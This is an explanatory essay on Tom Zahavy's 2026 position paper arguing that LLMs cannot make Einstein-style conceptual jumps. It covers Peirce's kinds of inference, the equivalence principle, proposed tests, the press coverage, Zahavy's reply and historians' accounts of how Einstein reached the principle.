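# "LLMs can't jump": the response to Tom Zahavy's paper and how it fares against AI-assisted discoveries

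## What the paper claims and what would count against it

*LLMs can't jump* (2026) is a position paper by Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn mainly by predicting text, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions and reason step by step. Zahavy argues that LLMs can find patterns in data and work out what follows from given assumptions, but cannot arrive at the new basic assumptions that a new scientific theory rests on. His test case is general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, completed in 1915. The "jump" in the title is the step by which Einstein reached the theory's starting points.

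Zahavy developed his argument while working on AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2026 and as a poster in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). That summer it drew wide press coverage and many objections. Meanwhile, AI systems were helping to produce results in mathematics, physics and biology that seem relevant to the argument. Zahavy makes several claims, some much stronger than others, so whether those results damage his argument depends on which claim is being tested.

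### Einstein's sketch and Peirce's three kinds of inference

In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew discovery as a cycle. It starts from sense experience (E). A curved line, the jump (J), runs from there to the axioms (A), the basic assumptions from which a theory's other statements follow. The only logical step is the next one, from the axioms to particular statements (S), which the scientist then compares with experience. Einstein thought that no chain of reasoning leads from E to A, and in his paper Zahavy tries to explain what happens there instead.

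Zahavy borrows his vocabulary from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who told kinds of inference apart by what they start from and what they yield. Peirce used three building blocks: a rule, a case that falls under it, and a result. He explained the scheme with a bag of beans, and the newsletter essay *LLMs for theory-building* takes up the same example to ask what language models can do:

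- Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white.
- Induction goes from cases and results to a rule. These beans are from this bag and they are white, so perhaps all the beans in the bag are white.
- Abduction goes from a rule and a result to a case. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans on the table are white, so perhaps they came from this bag.

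Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Induction can fail because the next bean out of the bag may be black, and abduction can fail because the beans on the table may have come from somewhere else. Zahavy also gives a programmer's version, in which the rule is a function, the case is its input and the result is its output. Deduction is running the function, induction is writing a function that passes a set of tests, and abduction is working back from an unexpected output to what could have caused it.

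But whoever guesses where the beans came from already knows the rule about the bag and infers only a fact. A mechanic who hears a squeal and suspects the fan belt is reasoning in the same way, and language models do this sort of thing routinely. Einstein started from a new rule. Zahavy includes this in his definition by writing that abduction infers a case "(or a new Rule)". *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026), which takes over much of his argument, extends the definition in the same way. The claim that language models cannot do abduction is plainly false if the term covers the beans and the fan belt, so it is a serious claim only if it refers to inventing rules.

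### Why induction falls short

Zahavy's main target is a theory of creativity that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set out in 2008, which treats discovery as compression. An astronomer who replaces a table of planetary positions with a short law that predicts them has compressed the table, and in Schmidhuber's theory the pleasure of discovery comes from watching the description shrink. Zahavy grants that compression works where data are plentiful. Programs have recovered differential equations from measurements and rediscovered conservation laws from simulated motion.

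Such programs need an error signal, a measurable gap between prediction and observation, and they learn by adjusting themselves to make that gap smaller. When the gap is already close to zero, it doesn't indicate what to change. Zahavy claims that physics was in this condition when Einstein began thinking about gravity in 1907.

He supports it with the history of one measurement. A body's inertial mass, m, is its resistance to being accelerated. Its gravitational mass, M, determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body, m × acceleration = M × g, where g is the local strength of gravity. If m and M are equal, they cancel, and everything falls with the same acceleration, g. Newton confirmed the equality to one part in a thousand using pendulums, Laplace to one part in ten million, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös to one part in a billion. These results leave nothing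 to correct for a system that learns by reducing its errors. But Einstein saw the equality as a coincidence that needed explaining, because Newton's theory gives no reason for the two masses to agree.

The one known anomaly was that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more than Newton's laws predict. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Zahavy thinks an AI built to compress data would have done the same, because adding a planet is a much simpler change than adopting a new geometry of space and time. The observations that favoured Einstein came later, above all Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight bending near the Sun.

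Zahavy considers a reply on behalf of the compression theory. Perhaps Einstein was compressing assumptions rather than data, since he was looking for a single account of inertia and gravity where Newton had two. Zahavy answers that the simplicity of general relativity is visible only in hindsight. Einstein went through wrong equations and abandoned mathematics, and the description grew more complicated before it grew simpler. This is a sensible answer, but it is a guess about how a compression-driven system would behave (he writes that it "might prefer" to patch Newton), and such a system could in principle get past the more complicated stages if it searched for long enough. Zahavy also cites studies from 2024 in which language models struggled to work out the rules of arithmetic, and a 2025 paper by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who showed that models can fit data well while missing the structure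 behind them. Those findings are about particular models at particular dates, so they cannot establish what language models can do in principle.

### Why deduction falls short

Deduction cannot supply axioms, because axioms are its premises. Most of what Zahavy writes on the subject is a long list of things he concedes that machines can do.

Zahavy allows that Einstein's motive was partly deductive. Newton's gravity acts instantly across empty space, while James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism works through fields that spread from place to place, and Einstein found it unacceptable that physics should contain both. Zahavy writes that an AI searching the scientific literature for contradictions could plausibly flag such a clash, much as a program flags faulty code. He even counts the idea of building a field theory of gravity on the model of Maxwell's equations as a deduction,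 which stretches the word. But he does not count finding the resolution as deduction, because someone can notice that two theories conflict without knowing which new assumption would reconcile them.

He then gives away most of the years between 1912 and 1915. Einstein had by then a set of requirements for the new theory, among them that it should hold for observers in any state of motion and that it should turn into Newton's law where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. With the mathematician Marcel Grossmann he went looking for equations that met them all. Grossmann found the right mathematical object, the Riemann tensor, which measures curvature, and came very close to the final answer. The two men then dropped it because they believed, wrongly, that it failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak, unchanging fields. The fault lay in what they had assumed about such fields. They published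 a defective theory in 1913, and Einstein needed two more years to get back to the right track. On 25 November 1915 he presented the finished equations:

Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it, and κ is a constant.

Zahavy sees this as a search among mathematical constraints, which current systems are suited to. So he concedes that a modern LLM, given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, could plausibly derive general relativity, and that working out Mercury's orbit from the finished equations is a checkable exercise in logic. He adds that AI systems could in theory have caught the mistake about static fields by trying different subsets of the assumptions. On his account, then, a machine can discard an axiom but can't come up with one it wasn't given.

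These concessions leave only a few ideas in dispute, the most important of which dates from 1907. They also limit the argument about error signals, because Einstein did have one near the end, though not when he set out. In Zahavy's account, Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that his 1913 theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, and he was thrilled that November when he got the correct one.

### The falling observer and the elevator

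In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark commissioned Einstein to write a survey of relativity. Special relativity, which Einstein had published two years earlier, covered only observers moving at constant velocity. While finishing the survey, he wanted to extend the theory to accelerating observers, and he had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, which was that a person falling freely from a roof feels no gravity. If the person lets go of a hammer, it stays alongside them, because both fall at the same rate. The person is therefore entitled to say that they are at rest and that no gravitational field is present.

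The elevator runs the same idea the other way. Imagine a physicist in a closed cabin in deep space, far from any planet, while something pulls the cabin upward with constant acceleration. The physicist releases a lead ball and a feather. In truth both float where they are and the floor rushes up to meet them, but from inside the cabin both appear to fall, and at exactly the same rate. Nothing that happens in the cabin distinguishes this from standing in a room on Earth. Einstein concluded that there is no difference to find. This is the equivalence principle, the assumption that, locally, gravity and acceleration have the same effects. ("Locally" matters because across a large region one could notice that gravity pulls toward the centre of a planet, in slightly different directions at different places.)

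The principle soon led to the conclusion that gravity bends light. A ray of light that enters an accelerating cabin through one wall hits the opposite wall a little lower, because the cabin moves up while the light crosses it. To a physicist inside, the ray appears to bend. If acceleration and gravity are equivalent, light must also bend in a gravitational field. Similar reasoning shows that clocks run slower deeper in a gravitational field. By 1912 Einstein had both effects in a theory of static fields. The principle also explained why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. All bodies fall alike because, seen from a freely falling cabin, none of them is being pulled.

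Zahavy divides the thought experiment into two stages. Einstein first produced an observation by imagining it, then explained it by abduction. Zahavy calls the whole process manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for reaching a new explanation by acting on a real or imagined situation. In Zahavy's reading, Einstein relied on bodily sensation. Physics had no words yet for what Einstein was after, and Einstein himself said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. He remembered the sensation of weight, found the imagined sensation of acceleration indistinguishable from it, and inferred that the two were one phenomenon.

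This is why Zahavy does not think existing AI methods come close. AlphaProof and some chess programs invent variations of a hard problem and learn from solving them, which resembles a thought experiment, but the rules of chess and the axioms of mathematics stay fixed throughout. In his view, ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must guess a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids, does call for an abductive leap, but it lacks the physical sensation. However, the evidence that sensation was essential consists of one historical case and Einstein's own recollections of it. Zahavy says in an author's note that he relies on established accounts and offers no new historical interpretation. The quotations show that Einstein thought in this way, but not that nobody could have reached the principle otherwise. Much of the later dispute is about whether someone could have.

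### Two existing systems and a proposed remedy

Zahavy compares an LLM to the "Chinese Room", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for shuffling characters, without understanding any of them. In Zahavy's view, an LLM handles the language of physics the same way, with no access to the falling bodies that give the language its meaning.

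He reaches the same verdict on two systems that build a research process around language models. The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in 2024, automates machine-learning research. According to Zahavy, it recombines existing concepts to improve a measured score. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system from 2025, has language models propose changes to a computer program while an automatic scorer keeps the versions that do better. Zahavy thinks it is excellent at optimising within a fixed framework, but points out that it depends on the score. Einstein had no such score to guide him. Zahavy evidently applies his argument to language models even when engineers have added search, code and automatic feedback, so a success by such a system would count as evidence about his thesis.

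Zahavy's remedy is the world model, a system that simulates an environment. He distinguishes simulators that one can only watch from those in which one can act. Veo, Google's video generator, shows an apple falling because unsupported things usually fall in the videos it learned from. Genie, a DeepMind model from 2024, also learns a set of actions, so an agent can act in the generated scene and change what happens. Zahavy writes that an AI would have to be able to take control of the simulated elevator and cut the cable to repeat Einstein's thought experiment. He is thinking of future versions of such systems that simulate physics consistently, and he suggests that they may also need strong convictions about how the world ought to be arranged, like Kepler's belief that the Sun was central.

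The paper contains no experiment on this proposal, and the proposal covers only part of the problem. A good simulator would supply experience, the E in Einstein's diagram, but the AI would still need to turn that experience into an axiom, a step Zahavy himself identifies as the critical bottleneck. An AI that used a world model to simulate an elevator might correctly predict where a ball will land, but it is an open question why it would also conclude that gravity and acceleration are the same.

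He also restricts the remedy to the physical sciences, which study the material world. He says the jump is universal and still necessary in mathematics and computer science, but that the simulation there would have to take place in "the abstract landscape of formal systems". He does not describe such a simulation. The restriction matters because many AI results of 2025 and 2026 are mathematical. If a language model made a real jump in mathematics, that would contradict the claim that it cannot jump, but it would be little evidence about whether a physicist needs to have felt weight.

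### The January preprint and the conference version

The preprint is dated 27 January 2026. Zahavy deposited it the next day, as sole author, in the PhilSci-Archive, a public repository for the philosophy of science. The conference version is titled *Position: LLMs can't jump*, and its abstract has the same wording as the January one, including the phrase "structurally incapable". Some pages list Oliver Nash as a second author of this version. In the January text, Zahavy credits Nash, a colleague, with a detailed timeline of Einstein's work. *Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026), one of the longer replies, cites the conference version under Zahavy's name alone and dates the poster to 9 July.

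The ICML version should have a section that the January text lacks. ICML requires position papers to answer credible opposing positions in a main-text section called "Alternative Views". The closest equivalents in the January text are its reply about compressing assumptions and its remarks on ARC-AGI.

An article on the technology news site The Decoder, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, describes two further passages that are not in the January text, so it may be based on a revised version. The less important one draws a parallel with Archimedes, who is said to have discovered the principle of buoyancy when he felt the water rise as he got into his bath. The other distinguishes two levels of abduction. The first is picking the most plausible explanation from a list of known ones, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. According to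 The Decoder, Zahavy concedes that language models can do this, but argues that they can't do the second, which is to invent a cause that there are no words for yet.

That concession narrows the thesis. According to the January abstract, generative AI lacks the mechanism for abduction, described as "the generation of novel explanatory hypotheses". Read literally, this means a model could not suggest a new explanation for a puzzling laboratory result, even one that uses only familiar terms. The version The Decoder reports allows for that and rules out only new basic concepts. A biological hypothesis that a model puts together from known mechanisms is therefore evidence against the broad claim, but hardly any evidence against the narrow one.

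### A strong claim and a weak one

Zahavy opens his conclusion by asking whether a modern AI, given the knowledge available to Einstein, could invent general relativity. He replies that "for current Large Language Models, the answer is no". This is the weak claim, because it covers only the models of early 2026 and one theory, which is among the great achievements in the history of physics. It could be true simply because those models were not yet good enough. If a later model with the same design succeeded, the claim would still have been correct when he made it.

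The paper's strong claim is that LLMs are "structurally incapable" of the jump. This means that something in the way they are built rules it out, so more data, computing power and training of the same kind would not help. The claim applies to every LLM, and it is why the paper recommends world models.

The natural test of the weak claim is to use a historical language model, one trained only on texts written before a chosen date. If a model trained only on texts from 1906 or earlier proposed the equivalence principle, that would refute both the weak and strong claims. Ordinary models are unsuitable for this test because their training data includes Einstein's work. Failures in such a test support the weak claim but provide little support for the strong one, since a small or poorly trained model may fail for many reasons. One success in any field is enough to refute the strong claim, as Farmer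 observes, provided that it is a jump and that the system had no simulated world to experiment in.

Farmer goes further in spelling out what would refute the position. His "Embodiment Necessity Thesis" holds that a reasoning agent must be in continuous contact with the physical world, through senses and movement, whenever it performs a scientific abduction. If so, a system working only with text, diagrams or equations should never recognise that two separately developed scientific structures are the same. The prediction is admirably precise, but it goes beyond what Zahavy wrote, as Farmer partly acknowledges by presenting the thesis as his interpretation. Zahavy asks for a simulator that an agent can act in, but he does not ask for a body or say that every abduction needs one.

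Both sides need to agree beforehand on what a jump is. Otherwise a defender of the thesis can explain away any success as a recombination of old ideas, and a critic can call any surprising answer a jump. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato tried to define a jump in advance in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026). They give a model part of a mathematical structure and ask for the rest. They use category theory, the study of mathematical structures and the maps between them, to compute the natural completion when there are no further conditions. Then they add conditions that rule out that completion and leave exactly one other.

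In their smallest example, a hidden set lies between a single input and a single output, and the natural choice is a set with one element. They then require an operation on the set that undoes itself when applied a second time, fixes the element tied to the input, and moves at least one other element. They allow at most three elements. One element is too few because it must stay fixed, and two are too few because the second has nothing to swap with. The only arrangement that fits has three elements, with the one tied to the input fixed and the other two swapped.

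Across 259 such puzzles, fourteen models gave the excluded natural completion only once in 13,300 answers. Three commercial models solved 159 of 162 trials in the main series. These figures count against the view that a language model always falls back on the most familiar answer. They show that a model can leave its default when told that the default is forbidden. They do not extend to Zahavy's claim because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, they supplied the conditions and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to come up with both.

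### Four questions for any claimed discovery

We can turn Zahavy's argument into four questions about any AI-assisted discovery: who chose the problem, what feedback the system had on whether it was right, whether the discovery needed a new concept or assumption, and what people contributed. Each question comes from a step in his reasoning.

The choice of problem comes from Zahavy's remarks on intent. A proof starts from a definite conjecture, but nobody had asked Einstein for a new theory of gravity. He was supposed to be writing a survey article. Zahavy expects language models to have trouble choosing such a problem, since hardly anything in the physics of the time suggested that Newton's gravity needed replacing. When a mathematician gives a model a famous open problem, other mathematicians have already judged it worth solving and stated it precisely.

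The question of the error signal is what told the system it was right. AlphaEvolve has its scorer. A system that writes formal proofs in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step, gets a definite result on each attempt and can try thousands of times. Einstein had no such check in 1907. But the presence of a signal does not by itself show that there was no jump. Balani and Panda take the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h a new constant. As they tell it, classical physics predicted that a hot body should radiate infinite energy, while measurements gave a finite amount. The error was enormous, but the assumption Planck used to remove it was still new, since neither the data nor the old theory contained it. Whether there was an error signal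 is therefore a separate question from whether the idea was new, and a discovery made with a reliable checker leaves the hardest part of Zahavy's case untested even when the idea is original.

The question of whether a discovery needed a new concept or assumption follows from the point that axioms are premises. In physics the question is fairly clear, because one can ask whether a result follows from existing theories. In mathematics, every ordinary theorem follows from accepted axioms, so if a jump literally had to be a new axiom, no proof by a person or a machine could count as one, however inventive. Since Zahavy says that the jump is universal, he must mean something wider for mathematics, such as a new definition or construction, or an unexpected way of seeing the problem. Specialists must then judge how new it was from the earlier literature, and they can disagree.

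Zahavy concedes that a language model could derive general relativity if it were given Einstein's assumptions, so it matters whether a human put the assumptions into the prompt, and the equivalence principle fits into one sentence. Farmer's own counterexample shows how hard it can be to tell what the human contributed. In July 2026 he gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a figure from a theory of gravitational waves. The model proposed, and then checked, that the core mathematics was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map dark matter. Nobody had mentioned cosmology to it in that session, but Farmer had told it to search the web for similar-looking images and examine where they came from. The figure also contained labels and equations, and the session was part of a longer research programme with the same model, so he could not rule out that something from earlier work had carried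 over.

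## How the press reported the paper and how Zahavy replied

Most of the press coverage came six months after the preprint. At least six articles appeared in French, Chinese and Serbian between 28 July and 8 August 2026, about three weeks after the poster session at ICML. Several presented the argument as the view of Google DeepMind, and some turned it into a claim that AI cannot discover or create anything. Zahavy objected to both readings in a post on X. Whether a report was wrong depends on whose view the paper states, whether the paper's claim concerns physics or all discovery, and whether it rules out the jump permanently or only for current models.

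### The Decoder's account

The exact date of The Decoder's English-language article is uncertain. It mentions neither the conference nor the mathematical results that AI systems were producing in July, which suggests that it came out before the others.

It is a careful report that attributes the argument to Zahavy by name, calls the text a position paper, and includes his concession that a model given Einstein's assumptions could probably derive general relativity. The headline, that language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might, is also close to the paper. "Revolutions" is the right word because Zahavy's test case is one, unlike most discoveries. The second half of the headline makes clear that he expects other kinds of AI to do better.

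The Decoder's article gets some details wrong. It lists AlphaProof among the systems with gold-level scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, but AlphaProof reached silver. It says Zahavy argues that "machines" can't invent a cause for which there are no words yet, although the remedy he proposes is a machine. A subheading reads "A jump requires a body", but Zahavy asks only for a simulation in which an agent can act. The article also leaves out his discussion of whether Einstein might have been compressing assumptions instead of data, which makes the lack of data in 1907 look more decisive than it is. It also omits the paragraph in which he limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

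### From 28 July to 8 August

The French news and opinion site Atlantico was the first of the summer outlets to cover the paper, with a short piece by Emmanuel Cahour on 28 July, *DeepMind et l'abduction manquante* (2026). Its headline attributes to Google DeepMind the view that AI does not yet have what it takes to make real scientific leaps. The introduction describes a document published by Google's AI subsidiary, in which "les chercheurs" ("the researchers") doubt that current models can take a step needed for any major discovery. The piece therefore attributes one author's view to a company and a group of researchers. But "yet" and "current models" are cautious wording, and the emphasis on major discoveries also fits the paper.

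A day later the Chinese technology outlet iFanr published a much longer article, *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026), which the news portal ifeng carried. The title means "AI can't come up with the next 'Wang's conjecture'". It refers to a *Guangxi Daily* profile of the mathematician Wang Hong, who had received the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, on 23 July. The profile was so popular that the newspaper printed extra copies. iFanr discusses Wang, then two conjectures that AI models had recently helped to settle, and then Zahavy. iFanr argues that AI can now prove hard conjectures but still couldn't have thought of Einstein's elevator.

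That is a good way to explain why the paper mattered in July, but Wang is an awkward example. Her best-known result, which she and Joshua Zahl published in 2025, is a 127-page proof of the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Other mathematicians had posed that question long before. Zahavy contrasts this kind of work, where the goal is "a specific open conjecture", with what Einstein did, so by the paper's standards the title should be about whoever posed the conjecture.

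iFanr illustrates abduction, the step that language models supposedly can't take, with someone who lets go of an apple, sees it float, and guesses that they must be in a lift in free fall. But this person already knows that things float in a falling lift and is only working out where they are. Like the mechanic's guess about the fan belt, this guess needs no new rule, so the example makes Zahavy's thesis look much easier to refute than it is.

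Otherwise the article covers more of the paper than the headlines elsewhere suggest. It describes Einstein's false start with Grossmann and reports that an AI might have caught their mistake, but adds that the AI might have done so faster than Einstein, which Zahavy doesn't say. It introduces Zahavy as a DeepMind researcher but then credits the company with presenting the paper at ICML and using the history of relativity to demolish the compression theory. It also calls every scientific change that starts from nothing a jump, without mentioning the restriction to physical science.

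The last part of the article discusses Zahavy alongside the mathematician Terence Tao, who had just given a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao asked the audience to suppose that AI will soon do a good share of research-level mathematics at an affordable cost and with some human supervision. By iFanr's account, he worried that AI would produce proofs faster than people could check them, explain them and work them into textbooks. He proposed that mathematicians give less credit for being first to a solution and more for verification and exposition. iFanr reasonably concludes that a jump by an AI would still need people who could judge what it had changed. The article ends by suggesting that AI may soon press the elevator button by itself, which doesn't fit well with the title.

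The most sweeping headline appeared in Serbian on 2 August, when the news aggregator Naslovi.net carried *Google DeepMind: LLM-ovi nikad neće dostici ljudski genije* (2026), or "LLMs will never reach human genius". The summary describes the paper as research that refutes Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of discovery as compression. "Refutes" is too strong, because the paper is an argument from one historical case.

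Three days later the French technology site Numerama published Lisa Imperatrice's *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* ("AIs can't jump", 2026) with different titles for different audiences. The article's description accurately attributes the claim to Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and limits it to current models, which "remain incapable" of the intellectual jump. The title that begins with the quotation credits a Google researcher with identifying the real limit of LLMs. In another title, a DeepMind researcher says that AI is incapable of producing anything new. The social media titles don't mention the researcher. On X, AI invents nothing "according to Google DeepMind", and on Facebook it invents "absolutely nothing", followed by a question to readers about whether creative genius will remain exclusively human.

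None of these stronger versions is consistent with the paper. Zahavy mentions that Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems, produced verified solutions to open research questions in 2025. Such solutions are new, but he argues that they do not require new axioms.

On 7 August the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu ran a commentary together with a Chinese translation of the paper. In *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*, Leng Mou (2026) asks whether a large model could invent relativity if someone fed it Einstein's knowledge. Zahavy poses nearly the same question, and the commentary names him and reproduces his distinction between the three kinds of inference. Huxiu's title for search engines and link previews is the much broader claim that large language models cannot achieve real scientific discovery.

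Leng Mou presents the paper as a challenge to the belief that larger models and more data will eventually produce an Einstein, and as a clear roadmap for building the next generation of scientific AI. The first description is a fair inference from the word "structurally", but the second is generous because Zahavy has not tested his proposal. The translation also draws a sharper line than the original between what models can and can't do. Zahavy writes that formulating the axioms "remains the bottleneck", which the translation renders as an insurmountable bottleneck. He writes in the abstract that a modern LLM "could plausibly" do the deductive work, but in the translation it can do that work proficiently.

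Atlantico returned to the subject on 8 August with *Quand les LLM peinent à inventer* (2026), an essay by Emmanuel Goffi, who teaches ethics at ISEP, an engineering school in Paris. The headline presents the paper as an American study showing that AI is not (yet) a genius at maths. Almost every part of this is misleading. The paper is a position paper and does not study how models perform. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. Zahavy concedes more to AI in mathematics than in any other field, and his case study comes from physics.

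The introduction is much better. It acknowledges that models solve increasingly complex problems, asks whether they are capable of real conceptual breaks, and says that a paper presented at ICML has revived the debate. A description written for search engines refers to the "supposed" limits of LLMs, so Atlantico presented the same essay both as a report of a study's findings and as a critical look at whether they were true. The timing probably partly explains the maths headline. AI systems had been in the news for weeks because of their proofs, and a paper about what AI can't do was easy to present as a response.

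### What the paper itself invited

The paper's layout caused some of the confusion about whose view it expressed. The first page lists the author as "Tom Zahavy, Google DeepMind" and carries a Google DeepMind copyright line. Zahavy is the only author, but he writes "we argue" throughout and switches to "I" only in the author's note at the end, where he explains that the project grew out of his own interest in the history of physics. An interview in which DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis called scientific invention the highest form of creativity prompted him to look into the subject. Reading the physicist Roger Penrose had already persuaded him that logic mattered more than new measurements in the discovery of relativity. A colleague then took an interest in a remark he had made about Penrose in a working document. The note describes a private interest pursued at work with help from colleagues,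 and nothing in it suggests that DeepMind had adopted his conclusion. He also uses the company's own AlphaEvolve as an example of a system that can't jump.

The sentence that restricts Zahavy's remedy to the physical sciences is in the final paragraph of the conclusion. The abstract in the *Position* listing at ICML refers only to "artificial scientific invention", so a journalist who read only the abstract would not have known about the restriction. Because the restriction doesn't cover his diagnosis, a report that extends the diagnosis to all of science is faithful to the paper. But a report is wrong to extend the evidence as well, as Atlantico's headline about maths does with the word "shows".

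The paper supports "never" for LLMs and "not yet" for AI in general. If LLMs are structurally incapable of the jump, they will never make it. The Serbian headline is right about that much, although "human genius" is a vague name for what they would lack. But Zahavy hopes that AI systems with world models will succeed, and Cahour's headline in Atlantico, that AI does not *yet* have what it takes, fairly states this view. Many of the reports use "AI" and "LLM" interchangeably, which makes the two claims seem to contradict each other.

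### Zahavy's reply

After the paper began to circulate on X, Zahavy posted a clarification there. He objected to people describing it as DeepMind "throwing cold water on AI for science" or taking it to argue that LLMs can never make real scientific discoveries. He wrote that the paper was "a personal position paper" and not the company's view. He had helped build AlphaProof and knew that colleagues at DeepMind, other AI companies and universities had made remarkable discoveries with LLMs, and he expected them to make more.

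Zahavy wrote that he had studied the invention of general relativity closely and asked what today's AI would still need to make "that exact kind of jump", thinking mainly of the equivalence principle. He said this ability was not necessarily the most urgent thing to give AI systems, since improving existing methods, which he was also working on, would very likely lead to many exciting discoveries soon. He also said it was "quite possible that I am wrong" and that scaling up current systems would be enough to produce new inventions in physics and elsewhere. However, he still held the position he had taken when he wrote the paper the previous winter.

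Zahavy's post makes clear whose view the paper expresses, but its complaint about the reports on discovery is less convincing. In the paper's introduction, he proposes that "scientific discovery requires a cognitive mechanism beyond induction and deduction", and a few paragraphs later he says that LLMs are structurally incapable of using it to make the jump. Together, these statements imply that LLMs can't make scientific discoveries, which is the claim in Huxiu's search title. Zahavy seems to use "discovery" in two senses. In the post, it means any new result worth having, including a proof, whereas in much of the paper it means the founding of a new theory. Only the post makes the narrower meaning consistently clear.

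His remark about scaling matters more for the argument. If larger versions of current systems could invent new physics, the obstacle today would be one of degree rather than structure. Zahavy can consistently defend his claim while admitting that it may be false, but the paper states it more confidently than the post does. The paper's conclusion says that the analysis "confirms" where the bottleneck lies, and that researchers who want AI to invent "must therefore move beyond" models that only learn from scientific papers. The post presents the same step as one promising idea among several, and not the first priority.

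"Current systems" is also ambiguous, because by the summer of 2026 many of them processed images and video as well as text and could run programs. If such a system made the jump after further scaling, Zahavy could say that the scaling had given it something like a world model. He doesn't say in the post whether he would count that as a refutation. He also doesn't withdraw the phrase "structurally incapable", which remains in the conference abstract, so critics who argue against the strong claim are responding to something he wrote.

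## The arguments for and against the thesis

Many readers who argued about the paper online in the summer of 2026 disputed its history of physics before they discussed AI. The history matters because Zahavy's evidence for the jump is a single episode in Einstein's life. If Einstein reached the equivalence principle by reasoning from known results, as trained physicists often do, the episode is much weaker evidence of what a language model lacks.

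### What Einstein had to go on

Part of the dispute was about the Michelson–Morley experiment, which in the 1880s failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Zahavy writes that Einstein "resolved the contradictions" of this experiment with special relativity in 1905. One commenter objected that Einstein's 1905 paper grew out of electrodynamics, the theory of moving charges and magnets, and never cites Michelson and Morley. Another replied that Einstein must have known of the experiment because he had read an 1895 monograph in which the physicist Hendrik Lorentz discusses it.

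Both can be right. The historian John Norton (2016), in *How Einstein Did Not Discover*, lists the power of a single experiment as one of four myths about Einstein's methods. In his account, Einstein worked for at least seven years, mostly on failed attempts to free electrodynamics from the ether, and thought of changing space and time only in the last few weeks. An oddity about magnets had helped to turn him against the ether. According to the ether theory, a magnet moving past a wire creates an electric field, which drives a current through the wire. If the wire moves past a resting magnet instead, there is no electric field, yet the same current flows. Einstein came to think that the presence of an electric field depends on the observer's motion.

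Einstein also used the magnet to explain his happiest thought, which he had in 1907. In an unpublished draft from 1921, quoted in Galina Weinstein's *Einstein's Pathway to the Equivalence Principle 1905-1907* (2012), he first compares the gravitational field to the electric field induced by a moving magnet, saying that it too has "only a relative existence". He then gives the man falling from the roof as the reason for believing this. Zahavy quotes the same passage at the start of his section on abduction but replaces the comparison with an ellipsis. The omission is unfortunate because the comparison shows a physicist carrying a pattern over from one theory to another, and a language model trained on a wide range of text could be expected to be fairly good at spotting such parallels.

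The rest of the draft relies on experiment. Einstein reasons that if one object fell differently from the others, the falling observer could use it to detect the gravitational field. Since "experience has shown with great precision" that no object does, the observer may consider himself at rest. A feeling of weightlessness cannot establish that all objects fall alike, because a person would feel the same if lead fell faster than wood by one part in a million, and the equivalence principle would then be false. Norton (1985), in *What was Einstein's Principle of Equivalence?*, likewise traces the breakthrough to the "unexplained empirical coincidence" of inertial and gravitational mass.

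The coincidence was centuries old, but Einstein had a particular reason to notice it in 1907. In *Einstein for Everyone*, the online textbook from which Zahavy takes his outline of the story, Norton explains that special relativity had made Newton's gravity untenable as it stood. Newton's force acts instantly across any distance, but in special relativity observers disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Physicists could repair this by letting gravity travel at the speed of light, and if anything there were too many good ways to do so. Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski, two of the leading mathematicians of the day, saw no great difficulty.

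Einstein tried such repairs and found that they made a body moving sideways fall slightly more slowly than one dropped from rest. He recalled in a 1933 lecture, quoted by Weinstein, that the rate of fall would also depend on a body's internal energy. Norton guesses that Einstein may have imagined a hot body falling differently from a cold one. The differences were far too small to measure, and other physicists who knew about them thought them harmless, but Einstein thought that bodies must fall exactly alike. Unlike the repairs, the equivalence principle gave him a gravitational field in which they have to, because only the floor accelerates.

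It is unclear how much of this was bodily intuition. One commenter argued that the principle is thoroughly unintuitive, since Aristotle had nothing like it and people needed two thousand years to discover inertia, so Einstein must have owed it to his physics degree. Another had found it obvious on first hearing and thought the hard part was framing it. Historians leave more room for imagination than the first commenter does. Norton describes Einstein's intuitions of these years as seeming "as much rationally as instinctively based". *The Genesis of General Relativity*, a large study of Einstein's notebooks, borrows "mental models" from cognitive science, according to a *Book Review* (2008) of its first two volumes. But a person can run a mental model of a box with objects in it without any bodily sensation. The record supports Zahavy in that Einstein imagined a situation and learned from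 it. It doesn't show that the sensation of weight led him to the principle, and it shows that many other things contributed.

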